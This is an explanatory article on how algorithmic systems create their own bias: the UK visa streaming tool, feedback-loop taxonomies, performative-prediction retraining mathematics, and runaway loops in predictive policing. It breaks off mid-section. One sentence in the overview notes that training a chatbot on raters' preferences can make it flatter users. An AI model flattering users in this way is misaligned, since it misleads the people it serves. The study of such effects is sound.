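# How AI systems produce their own bias through feedback loops, training rewards and deployment choices

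## What does it mean for an AI system to produce its own bias?

An AI system is biased if it errs consistently in one direction or treats some groups worse than others. Much of this bias comes from outside the system, as when a model learns from records of past discrimination and repeats the pattern. But some of it starts with the system. Its decisions can change the data it later learns from, its training can reward the wrong answers, and the organisation running it can use it in a way that turns a small difference between people into a large one. Researchers have looked for such effects in policing, lending, hiring, medicine and recommendation, and more recently in models that generate text and images.

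The "streaming tool", which the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, used to screen visa applications from 2015 to 2020, is a simple and fairly well documented case. It rated applications green (low risk), amber or red. The independent immigration inspectorate's 2017 report, *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*, describes it as a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions that ends in a rating. The colour set how much attention an application got. Officers in Croydon had a daily benchmark of 75 decisions on green visit applications and 25 on red ones. In January and February 2017 they refused 3.64% of 13,560 green applications and 51.41% of 6,421 red ones.

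Nationality helped determine an application's colour. British equality law generally forbids discrimination by nationality, but it lets a minister authorise closer scrutiny of particular nationalities in immigration work, and the Home Office kept a list of them. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020), an application from a listed nationality went red automatically. A nationality could get onto the list by accumulating "adverse events", which included visa refusals as well as overstaying and illegal working. Officers refused more of the red applications, and those refusals counted as adverse events that helped keep the nationality on the list, so its next applications went red too.

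An earlier version of the rule includes the actual numbers. Damian Green, then a Home Office minister, signed it in February 2011 as the *Equality (Transit Visa, Entry Clearance …) Authorisation 2011*. A nationality qualified for the list if, in at least one of the preceding three months, its visa refusals, adverse decisions and breaches of immigration law came to more than 150 in total and more than 50 for every 1,000 people admitted. A refusal counted as much as a breach. It also raised the rate in two ways, by adding one to the adverse events and taking one away from the people admitted.

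Suppose that 10,000 people of one nationality apply in a month, that everyone who gets a visa travels at once, and that nobody breaks any rules. At Croydon's refusal rate for green applications, there would be 364 refusals and 9,636 admissions, or about 38 adverse events per 1,000 admissions, which is under the threshold. At the rate for red applications, there would be 5,141 refusals and 4,859 admissions, or about 1,058 per 1,000, roughly twenty times the threshold. A nationality whose travellers all obeyed the law could therefore have stayed on the list through refusals alone. This is only an illustration, because the red applications came from many nationalities and the refusal rates date from six years after the rule.

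A new authorisation replaced this one in February 2015, just as Croydon was taking up the tool. In the statement announcing it (reproduced by Parallel Parliament, 2015), the minister promised a quarterly review of the listed nationalities. According to UK Human Rights Blog, refusals continued to be counted. The blog groups the tool with reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its own actions, but this cycle didn't need software that learns, because officials completed the feedback loop themselves each time they updated the list.

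Much of the argument depends on whether the red rating itself caused refusals, and that is hard to say. If the tool had been good at spotting weak applications, the red ones would have failed more often anyway. The claimants in the later court case argued that a red rating primed officers to look for reasons to refuse. Some evidence supports this, since an officer who wanted to approve a red application had to justify it to a more senior one, and when the 2017 inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to rely on the rating to defend them. However, inspectors in another report, quoted by the immigration-law service EIN, were confident that officers did not refuse red applications automatically. They were less sure that every green application got individual attention. Both observations fit a feedback loop that can occur without any prejudice, because an officer who spends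 three times as long on a red file will find more wrong with it and miss the same flaws in green files.

No court decided the point. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a campaigning charity, and Foxglove, a legal non-profit, challenged the tool in early 2020. According to the barristers' firm Monckton Chambers (2020), they argued that the tool discriminated by race and that its feedback loop made it irrational. On 3 August 2020 government lawyers replied that the Home Office would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process, but denied that the tool was discriminatory. Neal (2023), in *An inspection of visit visa operations*, dates the internal order suspending the tool to 6 August.

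### Inherited and endogenous bias

The word "bias" has two meanings. In statistics, it means systematic error, which makes predictions too high or too low on average. In law and everyday speech, it means unequal treatment of groups. A lender can have either without the other. Suppose 5% of borrowers in each of two groups default, but the lender's model predicts 8% for everyone. That is a systematic error, but it affects both groups equally. Now suppose the true rates are 5% and 8%, and the model, whose only input is group membership, predicts exactly those rates. The model has no systematic error, but if the lender accepts only people with a predicted risk below 6%, it rejects the whole second group, including the 92% who would have repaid.

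*Endogenous bias* is systematic error or unequal treatment that a system's own training, use or retraining produces. *Inherited bias* comes from outside the system. By one test, bias is inherited if it would still exist had the same organisation started from the same records but used the system differently, or not at all.

In practice the two kinds of bias occur together. Among real cases of discrimination, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) lists an algorithm that Austria's public employment service used to score job seekers on their employment prospects. The algorithm gave lower scores to women, older people and disabled people, which reduced their access to support programmes. To the extent that the scores reflected how employers already treated these groups, the bias was inherited. If losing support then kept them unemployed for longer, and that unemployment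 went into the data behind later scores, the extra disadvantage would be endogenous.

Feedback loops are one source of endogenous bias. A *feedback loop* is a cycle in which a system's outputs change the data or the people that determine its later outputs. A second source is training rewards, the scores that steer a model towards some answers and away from others during training. If the people who rate a chatbot's answers like flattery, training on their ratings can make the chatbot flatter users, even if the text it first learned from was no more flattering than people usually are. The third source is deployment, meaning an organisation's decisions about how to use a finished model. An employer who interviews only the ten top-scoring applicants out of a thousand can turn a slight gap in average scores into a very lopsided shortlist. A badly chosen reward or cut-off can cause harm on the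 first day of use, whereas a feedback loop has to repeat before it does.

### How a lender's decisions return to its model

The kind of model a lender uses is a formula with adjustable numbers. *Training* means adjusting those numbers until the formula's predictions fit a set of recorded cases, such as past borrowers whose repayment history the lender already knows. *Retraining* means fitting the model again on newer data, often data the lender gathered while using an earlier version. Lenders retrain because new cases can stop resembling the training data, for example when a recession arrives or an advertising campaign brings in younger applicants. This is called *distribution shift*. The lender's own decisions can also cause it, and the mathematics of predictions that change their own data is called *performative prediction*.

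Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Loop*, draw the whole process as a chain of stages, as control engineers do. For example, out of everyone who might want a loan, one woman applies. Nobody can directly observe her real capacity to repay. The lender sees her *features* (recorded facts such as a credit score), and the model uses them to predict the probability that she will repay. If the probability is above a cut-off, the lender makes the loan. She later repays or defaults, and this *outcome* joins her features in the data for the next round of training. If the lender turns her down, there is no outcome to record, a problem known as "selective labels".

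The decision comes near the end of this chain, but it can affect any earlier stage. Pagan and colleagues distinguish five feedback loops by the stage the decision changes, and they link each loop to the kind of bias it can affect.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example at the lender | Bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who enters the process | People who hear of many refusals stop applying | Representation bias |
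| Individual | The person's real characteristics | A loan pays for a course that raises the borrower's income | Historical bias |
| Feature | Only the recorded characteristics | A decision moves someone's credit score while their ability to repay stays the same | Measurement bias |
| Model | The training data | Only approved applicants add repayment records | Representation bias |
| Outcome | The result, before anyone observes it | A higher interest rate makes default more likely | Measurement bias |

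Representation bias means that the data include too many or too few people from some groups, compared with the population the model is meant for. Historical bias means that the data, even if accurate, describe a world in which one group is already worse off. Measurement bias means that a recorded number is an inaccurate measure of what it stands for.

The individual loop and the feature loop can look identical to a lender, because a group's credit scores fall after a round of refusals in both, but they need different remedies. In the feature loop, only the scores have changed, so a better measure of creditworthiness would solve the problem. If the refusals have made people poorer, as in the individual loop, a better measure would only record their poverty more precisely, and the lender will have to change how it treats them. The outcome loop is hard to detect by checking predictions against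 results. When a lender charges someone more because it predicts they are risky, the higher charge can help cause a default, which the check then counts as a successful prediction.

Pagan and colleagues sorted 24 papers into their scheme. Fourteen involved a feature loop, five a model loop and only one an outcome loop. These counts give some indication of what researchers had studied up to 2023, but little indication of how common each loop is in practice. They also label a loop "adversarial" if it runs through people's strategic behaviour, such as when applicants open credit cards only to raise their scores. The scheme shows where a loop can run, but determining how strongly it runs requires data from the particular system.

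The visa tool fits the scheme quite well. A refusal raised a nationality's recorded risk without any change in how its citizens behaved, so this was a feature loop that operated on a whole nationality at once. There may have been a sampling loop too. Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* reports that academic and non-profit organisations had given up trying to bring colleagues from certain countries to the UK, though this is the claimants' own account and includes no numbers.

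### Reinforcing and damping loops

Pagan and colleagues conclude that feedback loops can perpetuate, reinforce or reduce bias, and simple arithmetic shows how the same loop can do any of the three.

Suppose that in a lender's original data one group defaults 4 percentage points more often than another, and the lender charges the riskier-looking group more. Each point of predicted gap then adds half a point to the next gap in defaults, on top of the original 4. Over successive rounds of retraining, the gap goes 4, 6, 7, 7.5, and approaches 8. This loop is *reinforcing*, but it settles. Of the final 8 points, 4 are inherited and 4 are endogenous. If each predicted point added more than one point, the gap would keep growing until something else stopped it, such as nobody in the group being able to get a loan.

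A lender could instead respond to predicted risk with help, such as smaller loans or a more patient repayment schedule. If each point of predicted gap takes half a point off the next one, the gap goes 4, 2, 3, 2.5, 2.75 and settles at about 2.7. This loop is *damping*, because the groups end up closer together than they were in the original data. The gap overshoots on the way because the lender withdraws some of the help after a good round for the group. If the lender overreacts, and each predicted point takes 1.2 points off, the overshooting gets worse every time. The gap then goes 4, −0.8, 5.0, −2.0, 6.3, and the two groups trade places at each retraining. This loop *oscillates*, so someone who looked at only one round could report a bias against either group, depending on the round.

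Real systems can contain several feedback loops that work against each other, and the streaming tool's successor may be one such system. For a while after August 2020, the Home Office sorted visit applications by recent travel, the cost of the trip relative to income, employment and length of stay, but not by nationality. Its guidance brought back a list of nationalities in October 2021. According to Neal, ordinary refusals no longer count towards the list under the newer criteria, but asylum claims and refusals under particular paragraphs of the Immigration Rules do. Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of overstayers*, finds that the risk profiles in the current routing system use much the same data, namely asylum claims by people who had received visas and refusals for false statements or documents. Between January 2024 and June 2025, that system sent 896,185 of 4,229,875 visit applications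 (21.2%) down the "complex" route.

A refusal for a forged bank statement is much better evidence of risk than a refusal for any reason, so the change removes much of the old loop. Some reinforcement could remain, because officers who check one group's documents more closely will probably find more forgeries in that group. But the asylum figures could have the opposite effect. Only people who got a visa can add to them, so if officers refuse more applicants from a country, its asylum claims should fall and it should start to look safer. Officials told Neal's inspectors that they refresh the list twice a year, so a country could in principle drop off it and return a year later, after its visas and asylum claims had risen. The Home Office keeps the profiles secret, so outsiders cannot tell which effect is larger.

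## What happens when a model is retrained on data it has influenced?

A lender that retrains its model is partly studying the effects of its own earlier decisions. Economists faced the same problem with published forecasts. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that theory and statistics alone could never forecast an economy, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so change the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the reply that Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, gave in 1954. The argument uses a square graph, with the forecast running from 0 to 1 along the bottom and the outcome it causes from 0 to 1 up the side. A forecast comes true wherever the curve of outcomes meets the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal, and a curve without jumps must meet the diagonal somewhere as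 it crosses the square from left to right. So at least one forecast will come true even after everyone has read it. The argument doesn't show how to find that forecast or whether its outcome would be desirable.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the question into machine learning. Ordinary training assumes that data come from a fixed source. The paper replaces that source with a *distribution map*, D(θ), which gives the data that appear once somebody deploys a model whose adjustable numbers are θ. For a lender, D(θ) covers who applies, with what features, and who repays. A *loss function* gives each prediction a penalty, such as the squared difference between prediction and outcome, and a model's error is its average loss over D(θ). The model therefore affects its own error through both its predictions and the data used to judge them.

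### Stable and optimal models

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data its predictions help produce would leave it unchanged. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest error of any model when each is tested on the data its own predictions help produce. When predictions don't influence the data, the same model meets both definitions.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show the difference between a stable model and an optimal one. In a version with numbers, cases come in two types, A and B, and without any influence from the model, some event happens in 70% of A cases and 30% of B cases. The model predicts 50% plus θ for A and 50% minus θ for B. Each point of θ raises the true rate for A by a fifth of a point and lowers the rate for B by the same amount. The stable model has θ at 25 points. It predicts 75% for A, and its influence raises the true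 rate from 70% to 75%, so the prediction is correct. The optimal model has θ at about 33 points. It predicts 83% for A when the true rate is only 77%, so it is wrong on average, but its squared error is smaller (0.183 against 0.188) because its more extreme predictions move the true rates further from 50%, where outcomes are hardest to predict.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two routes to a low error "learning" and "steering". Retraining relies only on learning, so it can stop at a stable model without anyone discovering that a better one exists. They compare stable models to echo chambers because the data never give a reason to change the model. Finding an optimal model usually means deploying other models to see what data they produce.

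### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model, whatever the starting point, if εL/μ is below 1.

- ε is the *sensitivity* of the data to the model: the furthest the data can move when the model's numbers change by one unit. The measure of movement is the "earth mover's distance", the least work it would take to reshape one heap of data into the other.
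- L is the *smoothness* of the loss. Training adjusts a model by following the slope of the loss, and L limits how much that slope can change when a data point moves by one unit.
- μ is the *curvature* of the loss: the least amount by which the slope steepens for each unit that the model moves away from its best fit.

(The original paper writes β for L and γ for μ.) The proof follows the same steps. If the deployed model changes by one unit, the data move by at most ε. The slope at the old best fit then changes by at most εL, and because the slope steepens by at least μ per unit, the new best fit is at most εL/μ away. If εL/μ is 0.5 and two lenders start with different models but face the same population, their models will be at most half as far apart after one retraining, and at most about a thousandth as far apart after ten.

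Retraining is guaranteed to settle only if every part of the condition holds. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the loss is a straight line, with no curvature, and retraining moves the model back and forth between the two ends of its permitted range forever, however weak the feedback. But the condition describes the worst case, and a particular system can fail it and still settle. They simulated credit scoring with the records of 18,357 people, who could alter three features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look less risky. Retraining settled in a few rounds when people could alter these features only slightly, and diverged when they could alter them a lot. A variant that moved the model one small step per round also settled when the possible alterations were slight, although none of the settings met the theorem's stricter cut-off for that variant.

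### A formula for each round

The convergence condition gives little information about where retraining ends up or what to do when feedback is strong. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) answers both questions for a more specific kind of feedback. It assumes that the average outcome among people with the same features equals s + β × the deployed prediction. The *stable signal*, s, is the part that doesn't depend on the deployed model. The *feedback strength*, β, is how much the average outcome rises when the deployed prediction rises by one unit. β is positive if a prediction of default leads to a higher interest rate and so to more defaults. It is negative in an example from *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), where a hospital model's prediction of a high readmission risk prompts follow-up care that prevents the readmission.

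Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty, δ times the square of the prediction. Penalties like this are a form of *regularisation*, which normally serves to stop a model from fitting noise. Take people with one set of features, and call their average outcome m. The new prediction, a, has to minimise (a − m)² + δa². The slope of that expression is 2(a − m) + 2δa, which is zero when a = m/(1 + δ). Since m is s + β × the current prediction,

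**next prediction = (s + β × current prediction) / (1 + δ)**

The formula does not include the mix of applicants. Deployment can make some kinds of applicant rarer, but the best prediction for each kind stays the same as long as no kind disappears entirely and the model is flexible enough to fit each one separately.

Predictions stop changing when they reach s/(1 + δ − β). Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to that value by β/(1 + δ), so predictions converge if β is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. The general condition gives the same range, because for this loss L is 2 and μ is 2(1 + δ), and ε is the size of β if feedback shifts all outcomes equally. The reinforcing loop described earlier, in which the gap went 4, 6, 7, 7.5, follows the formula with s = 4, β = 0.5 and no penalty.

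If there is no penalty, predictions grow without limit when β is above 1. Hardt's example is a video platform that gives more prominence to videos it expects people to watch for longer. Suppose a video gets one minute of viewing because of its quality, plus two more for each minute predicted (β = 2). Starting from zero, the predictions rise to 1, 3, 7 and then 15 minutes with successive retraining. With a penalty of δ = 3, they rise to 0.25, 0.375 and 0.44, and eventually settle at 0.5.

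The penalty also changes the fixed point. When the platform predicts half a minute, people watch for two minutes, four times the prediction. In general, the settled prediction is too small by a factor of 1 + δ. The videos stay in the same order, since the prediction for a video whose quality earned two minutes would settle at one minute, above this one's half minute. Hardt concludes that retraining recovers the direction of the stable signal but not its size, even when the model's influence is much stronger than the signal, and extends the argument to language models trained partly on their own output. The direction may be enough for a platform that only ranks videos, but a lender that sets interest rates needs the actual numbers. To recover them, it would have to know β, which it can estimate from successive models if β stays constant.

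### Two groups with the same signal

Retraining preserves the order only if β is the same for everything the model ranks. If β varies from case to case, as Hardt's formula allows, retraining can create a difference between groups that had none.

Suppose two groups of borrowers have the same stable signal, 0.2, so that 20% of each would default if the lender's predictions had no effect. The lender charges more when it predicts more risk. Most people in the first group have savings and can absorb the higher charge, so the group's feedback strength is 0.2. People in the second group have few savings, so its feedback strength is 0.6. The first model predicts 0.2 for everyone, and there is no penalty (δ = 0). For the second group, the first retraining gives a prediction of 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32, and the next gives 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.32 = 0.392.

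| Retraining | First group | Second group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.248 | 0.392 | 0.144 |
| 3 | 0.2496 | 0.4352 | 0.1856 |
| Eventually | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In every round the second group defaults more often than the model predicted, which looks to the lender like good evidence that it was too lenient. Eventually half the group defaults, as predicted, and comparing predictions with outcomes reveals no error for either group. A model's predictions can therefore match its data even when the model has created a gap between groups. All 25 points of the gap here are endogenous, although the second group's lack of savings, which made it vulnerable, may well be inherited. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves more generally that accurate predictions of social events are always achievable,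 however the predictions influence the data, but are often undesirable.

Lower error would not be a safe guide either. If the lender predicts f for the second group, the average squared error on the resulting data is 0.2 + 0.2f − 0.2f². This is highest at f = 0.5, the prediction that retraining reached, because a group is hardest to predict when half its people default. Perdomo and colleagues prove that error can curve this way even where retraining is certain to converge. The error is lowest, at 0.2, when the lender predicts either 0 or 1. In the first case 20% of the group defaults and in the second 80% does, but a lender comparing only error would have no reason to prefer the first.

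Unequal feedback can also reverse which group is riskier. A third group with a stable signal of 0.3 and a feedback strength of 0.2 would start out riskier than the second group but settle at a lower default rate, 37.5%. A penalty of δ = 0.5 helps somewhat. The original two groups' default rates then settle at 23% and 33% instead of 25% and 50%, but the lender underestimates the risk of both by a third.

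Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*, construct stable models that are unfair. In one example, 70% of a service's users have a true value of 1 and 30% have a true value of 0, and the model must give everyone the same prediction. Its best choice is 0.7, which gives squared errors of 0.09 for the majority and 0.49 for the minority. People leave a service that works badly for them, and on the paper's assumptions the minority's share falls by four percentage points in the first round. The next model suits the minority even less. At the stable point, the model's error is zero because no one from the minority is left.

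In Jin and colleagues' other example, nobody leaves. Half of each group is qualified, and applicants can inflate their scores, but those in the larger group can do so by much more. Retraining raises the pass mark from 0.5 to 0.625 to offset the inflation. The new mark classifies everyone in the larger group correctly but is only 88% accurate for the smaller group, where it wrongly rejects nearly a quarter of qualified applicants and makes no other errors. They also show that standard fairness corrections, such as a penalty on the difference between the groups' errors, can stop retraining from converging.

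### When change from outside helps

Data also change for reasons unrelated to the model. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) treat each round's data as a mixture in which a share α comes from a source the model doesn't affect and the rest depends on the model. The condition for retraining to keep up becomes (1 − α)εL/μ < 1. A system with εL/μ = 1.5 fails the original condition, but if 40% of its data come from outside, the left side of the new condition is 0.9 and the system meets it.

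Including data from an outside source that stays the same limits how far feedback can shift a model's predictions. Suppose that half of each group's records in the two-group example come from borrowers whom the lender's predictions don't affect, 20% of whom default. The effective feedback strengths fall to 0.1 and 0.3, and the predictions settle at 0.22 and 0.29, so the predicted gap shrinks from 25 points to about 6. But among the borrowers whom the predictions do affect, default rates would still be 24% and 37%.

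If the outside source keeps changing, as it might through booms and recessions, the stable model changes with it, and each retraining fits the conditions of the previous round. Lee and Zrnic tested both fixed and changing outside sources with credit records from 30,000 people. They simulated applicants who adjusted their features to get better scores, and mixed them with outsiders who did not. A larger share of outsiders reduced the accumulated error relative to the stable model when the outsiders' features were fixed, but increased it when those features jumped at random every round. Both the applicants' reactions and the outside changes were simulated, so the experiment tests the mathematics, not how real applicants behave. A steady outside source can also keep pulling the model back towards inherited bias.

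### Where the assumptions fail

The convergence theorem requires small changes in the model to cause only small changes in the data, and cut-offs violate this. Suppose a hospital treats every patient whose predicted risk of illness is 50% or more, the treatment always works, and untreated patients always fall ill. If the model predicts a high risk, everyone is treated and stays well, so the next model predicts a risk of 0%. Then nobody is treated and everyone falls ill, so the model after that predicts 100%. The predictions alternate forever, and no stable model exists. Perdomo and colleagues give this sequence as an abstract example, but Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, point out that people in medicine and education often act on cut-offs. They add that when feedback is strong, finding a stable model can be computationally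 intractable even where one exists.

Their solution is to choose at random among several models. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no local minimum above the lowest point), some random mixture always comes as close to stability as desired, whatever the feedback. At the imaginary hospital, the mixture would predict 49.9% for a random half of the patients and 50.1% for the others. The hospital would treat only those given 50.1%, half of all patients would fall ill, and no single prediction would fit the combined data noticeably better. This solves the mathematical problem, but whether identical patients get treated would now depend on chance.

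Hardt's formula doesn't require feedback to be weak because it assumes that the response has a known form, a straight line either in the outcome itself or, for yes-or-no outcomes, in the logarithm of the odds. Real responses may bend. An S-shaped curve can cross Simon's diagonal three times. Retraining then usually settles at the low or the high crossing, depending on where it started, so an error in the first model becomes permanent. The general theorem doesn't assume a particular form, but it requires the loss to have curvature that most neural network losses lack.

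Both approaches, in their basic versions, also assume that one organisation deploys one model at a time. If two lenders serve the same borrowers and each has a feedback strength of 0.6, either lender's predictions would settle down if it operated alone. Together, their predictions follow s + 1.2 × the current prediction, which grows without limit, and neither lender could find the cause by studying only its own influence. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner survey extensions in which several decision-makers retrain at once and still converge, under suitable limits on the combined response. They also discuss models of populations with memory. The basic distribution map has no memory, so the same model always induces the same data, even though a default can stay on a borrower's credit file for years.

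The theory also assumes that the lender learns every applicant's outcome, even if it rejects them. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows why this matters, using an example in which predictions don't influence anybody. All applicants would repay, but 90% are of one type and 10% of another. The model has a single adjustable number, which cannot go below zero, and any positive value gives the common type a low score and the rare type a high one. If the lender saw everyone's outcomes, training would set the number to zero and the lender would accept everybody. But if it sees only the outcomes of people it accepts, and starts with any positive value, it lends only to the rare type, sees every loan repaid, and raises the number as far as it will go. It then rejects 90% of applicants indefinitely, because it can't learn from the repayment records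 it collects that they would have repaid too.

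## Do crime predictions send police back to the same places regardless of crime?

Officers on patrol can discover crimes only in the places they visit, just as a lender learns about repayment only from the people it accepts. *Predictive policing* software uses past crime records to forecast where crimes are likely, and commanders send patrols there. If the patrols find crimes that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, the new records raise the area's next forecast, whether or not it has more crime than other areas.

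Most of the research concerns PredPol, a program that almost sixty US cities used by 2015, according to *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023). PredPol divides a city into boxes 500 feet on a side. Its forecast for each box is a constant background rate plus a contribution from every recent crime there. Each contribution fades exponentially with time, as in models of earthquake aftershocks. The inputs are the type, place and time of recorded crimes, and do not include race. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* reports that the Los Angeles police dropped PredPol in spring 2020, and that the California cities of Santa Cruz and Oakland banned predictive policing in June 2020 and January 2021, respectively.

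The simulation that made the feedback loop widely known was also set in Oakland. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the Oakland police's records of drug crime. They estimated actual drug use from a national health survey and found it fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents. At this stage, the forecasts were repeating a bias already in the records. Lum and Isaac then assumed that patrols would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed the extra crimes back into it. Its forecasts for the targeted places rose increasingly far above those for everywhere else.

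The 20% was an assumption, and PredPol did not forecast drug crime. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the non-profit Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Lum replied that they chose drug crime because health surveys provide an independent measure of it, and that any records with uneven coverage would cause the same problem. The simulation can't show whether the loop is strong enough to matter for burglary or car theft.

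### Drawing patrols from an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled the problem in a form simple enough to solve exactly. One officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for A and black for B. Every day the officer draws a ball at random, visits the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, a new ball of the same colour goes in. An area with 60% of the records therefore gets about 60% of the visits. Ensign and colleagues count the system as successful if each area's share of patrols ends up equal to its share of crime. A police force might reasonably prefer another target, such as preventing as many crimes as possible, but this one makes errors easy to measure.

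Suppose first that both areas have the same crime rate, so that a visit to either is equally likely to turn up a crime. If A happens to have 62% of the records, it gets 62% of the visits and, on average, 62% of the new records. Nothing pulls the split back towards 50%. Each new ball also changes the proportions less than the one before as the urn fills, so the split eventually settles at a value drawn at random from a *beta distribution*, whose shape depends only on the number of balls of each colour at the start. With one ball of each colour, every split from 0 to 100% is equally likely. With 609 and 379 balls, the numbers of past incidents in Oakland's two busiest areas in the data, the first area's share would almost always stay within about three points of 62%, although it should be 50% if crime rates are equal.

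Now suppose that a visit turns up a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. If A's current share of the records is x, then on average

**A's share of new records = 0.10x / (0.10x + 0.11(1 − x))**

At x = 50%, A supplies 47.6% of the new records, which equals its share of crime. But those records lower x, so the officer visits A less often. By the time x reaches 47.6%, A supplies only 45.2% of new records. A's share of new records is lower than x at every value of x except 0 and 100%, so x keeps falling. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run all the patrols go to B, even though crime in the two areas differs by only one percentage point.

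The theorem shows where the process ends up but not how quickly, and it can be extremely slow. Whenever B's records grow by 1.1%, A's grow by about 1%, so B's records have to multiply by 2,048 before the ratio of A's records to B's falls by half. If each area starts with 50 records and we ignore chance, an officer making one visit a day would take nearly 4,000 years to reach that point. Dropping old records makes the process much faster because new ones then count for more, and PredPol does drop them. When Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland areas, each record had a 1% chance of being dropped every day. The busier area had 56.7% of the estimated drug use, but within 1,000 simulated days it was getting practically all the patrols.

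### When residents report crimes

The public also reports crimes to police, including crimes in places police don't patrol. These reports are like the steady outside source of data in the previous section, because they keep arriving no matter how the officer's visits are divided.

Suppose that residents' reports and patrol discoveries each carry half the weight, and that both match the true crime rates of 10% in area A and 11% in area B. Reports arrive from both areas every day, while discoveries come only from the area the officer visits. If x is A's share of patrols, then on average A gains 0.05x from discoveries plus 0.05 from reports, and B gains 0.055(1 − x) plus 0.055. The split stops changing when A's share of these gains equals x, which happens when x² − 22x + 10 = 0. The only solution between 0 and 1 is x ≈ 0.464, so the runaway shrinks to a small skew, with A receiving 46.4% of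 patrols compared with its true share of 47.6%.

The skew depends on how much weight the reports get and how much the areas' actual crime rates differ. The table gives area A's long-run share of patrols from the same calculation.

| Weight of reports | Crime rates of 10% and 11% | Crime rates of 10% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 37.6% | 8.9% |
| 50% | 46.4% | 26.8% |
| 90% | 47.5% | 32.5% |
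| 100% (A's true share) | 47.6% | 33.3% |

For many crimes, the lower rows of the table are probably closer to reality. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses make about 80% of crime reports, and police at the scene make about 6%. If police discoveries made up 6% of the records in the first example, A would settle at 47.5%. But drug possession and traffic offences often have no victim to call the police, so a forecast based on them would be closer to the top rows.

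All of this assumes that residents report crime at the same rate everywhere. Suppose instead that the two areas have equal crime, but people in A report half as much of it as people in B. With half the weight on reports, A ends up with a third of the patrols, although it has half the crime. The patrols don't correct this error because they discover crimes in proportion to their visits, so their records show the same split as the reports.

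This kind of error is common and mostly inherited. The same 2024 paper cites a district where police tended to reject complaints from white working-class residents, while people in racially mixed communities were less willing to complain. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues that used only crimes reported by victims, not those discovered by patrols. Districts with low reporting rates got fewer predicted hot spots than their actual crime warranted. This problem is hard to detect from police data alone. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area's records with those of similar areas to find unusual reporting patterns, but cautions that these patterns don't estimate how much crime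 is missing from the records.

### Correcting the records

Ensign and colleagues propose filtering the data that go into the forecasting software, without changing the software itself. In their urn model, an officer who discovers a crime draws a second ball and records the crime only if its colour differs from the first ball's. A crime discovered in A therefore enters the data with a probability equal to B's share of the balls in the urn.

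Suppose A gets 90% of the visits. Its crimes then enter the data at a rate of 0.9 × A's crime rate × 0.1, and B's enter at 0.1 × B's crime rate × 0.9. Both products contain 0.09, so new records arrive in proportion to the two crime rates. The same holds for any other division of patrols. With crime rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, A settles at its true share of 47.6%.

When patrols are split 90–10 between two areas with equal crime, the rule discards 82% of the discoveries. Inverse probability weighting has the same effect without discarding any. It weights each discovery in inverse proportion to the chance that a patrol was there to make it. Reports from residents don't need thinning, since they don't depend on where the officer goes.

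Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction rule on PredPol itself, simulating 300 years of policing for each pair of Oakland areas. Without the correction, the forecasts varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right ratio. With it, they stayed around the right ratio but were still noisy. Reweighting patrol discoveries can't make up for calls that residents never made, and Ensign and colleagues warn that the correction may fail if discoveries or reports don't match true crime rates.

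The correction also requires every area to have some chance of a visit. In the simulation, the officer chose between areas at random, but real forecasting systems usually send patrols to a fixed number of top-ranked areas. An area that never makes the list produces no discoveries to reweight. This practice can also create hot spots by itself. Semsar and colleagues describe an experiment in which Chapman and colleagues scattered artificial crimes at random and sent simulated patrols to PredPol's ten highest-ranked areas. Clear hot spots formed within 48 days, but none formed when the experimenters removed the feedback.

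### Evidence from real patrols

The best-known field test took place in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers in a division received a map of 20 boxes to patrol when they had time between other duties. PredPol's algorithm picked the boxes on randomly chosen days and a crime analyst picked them on the others, but the officers didn't know which. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared the arrests on the two kinds of day. Brantingham and Mohler were co-founders and directors of PredPol.

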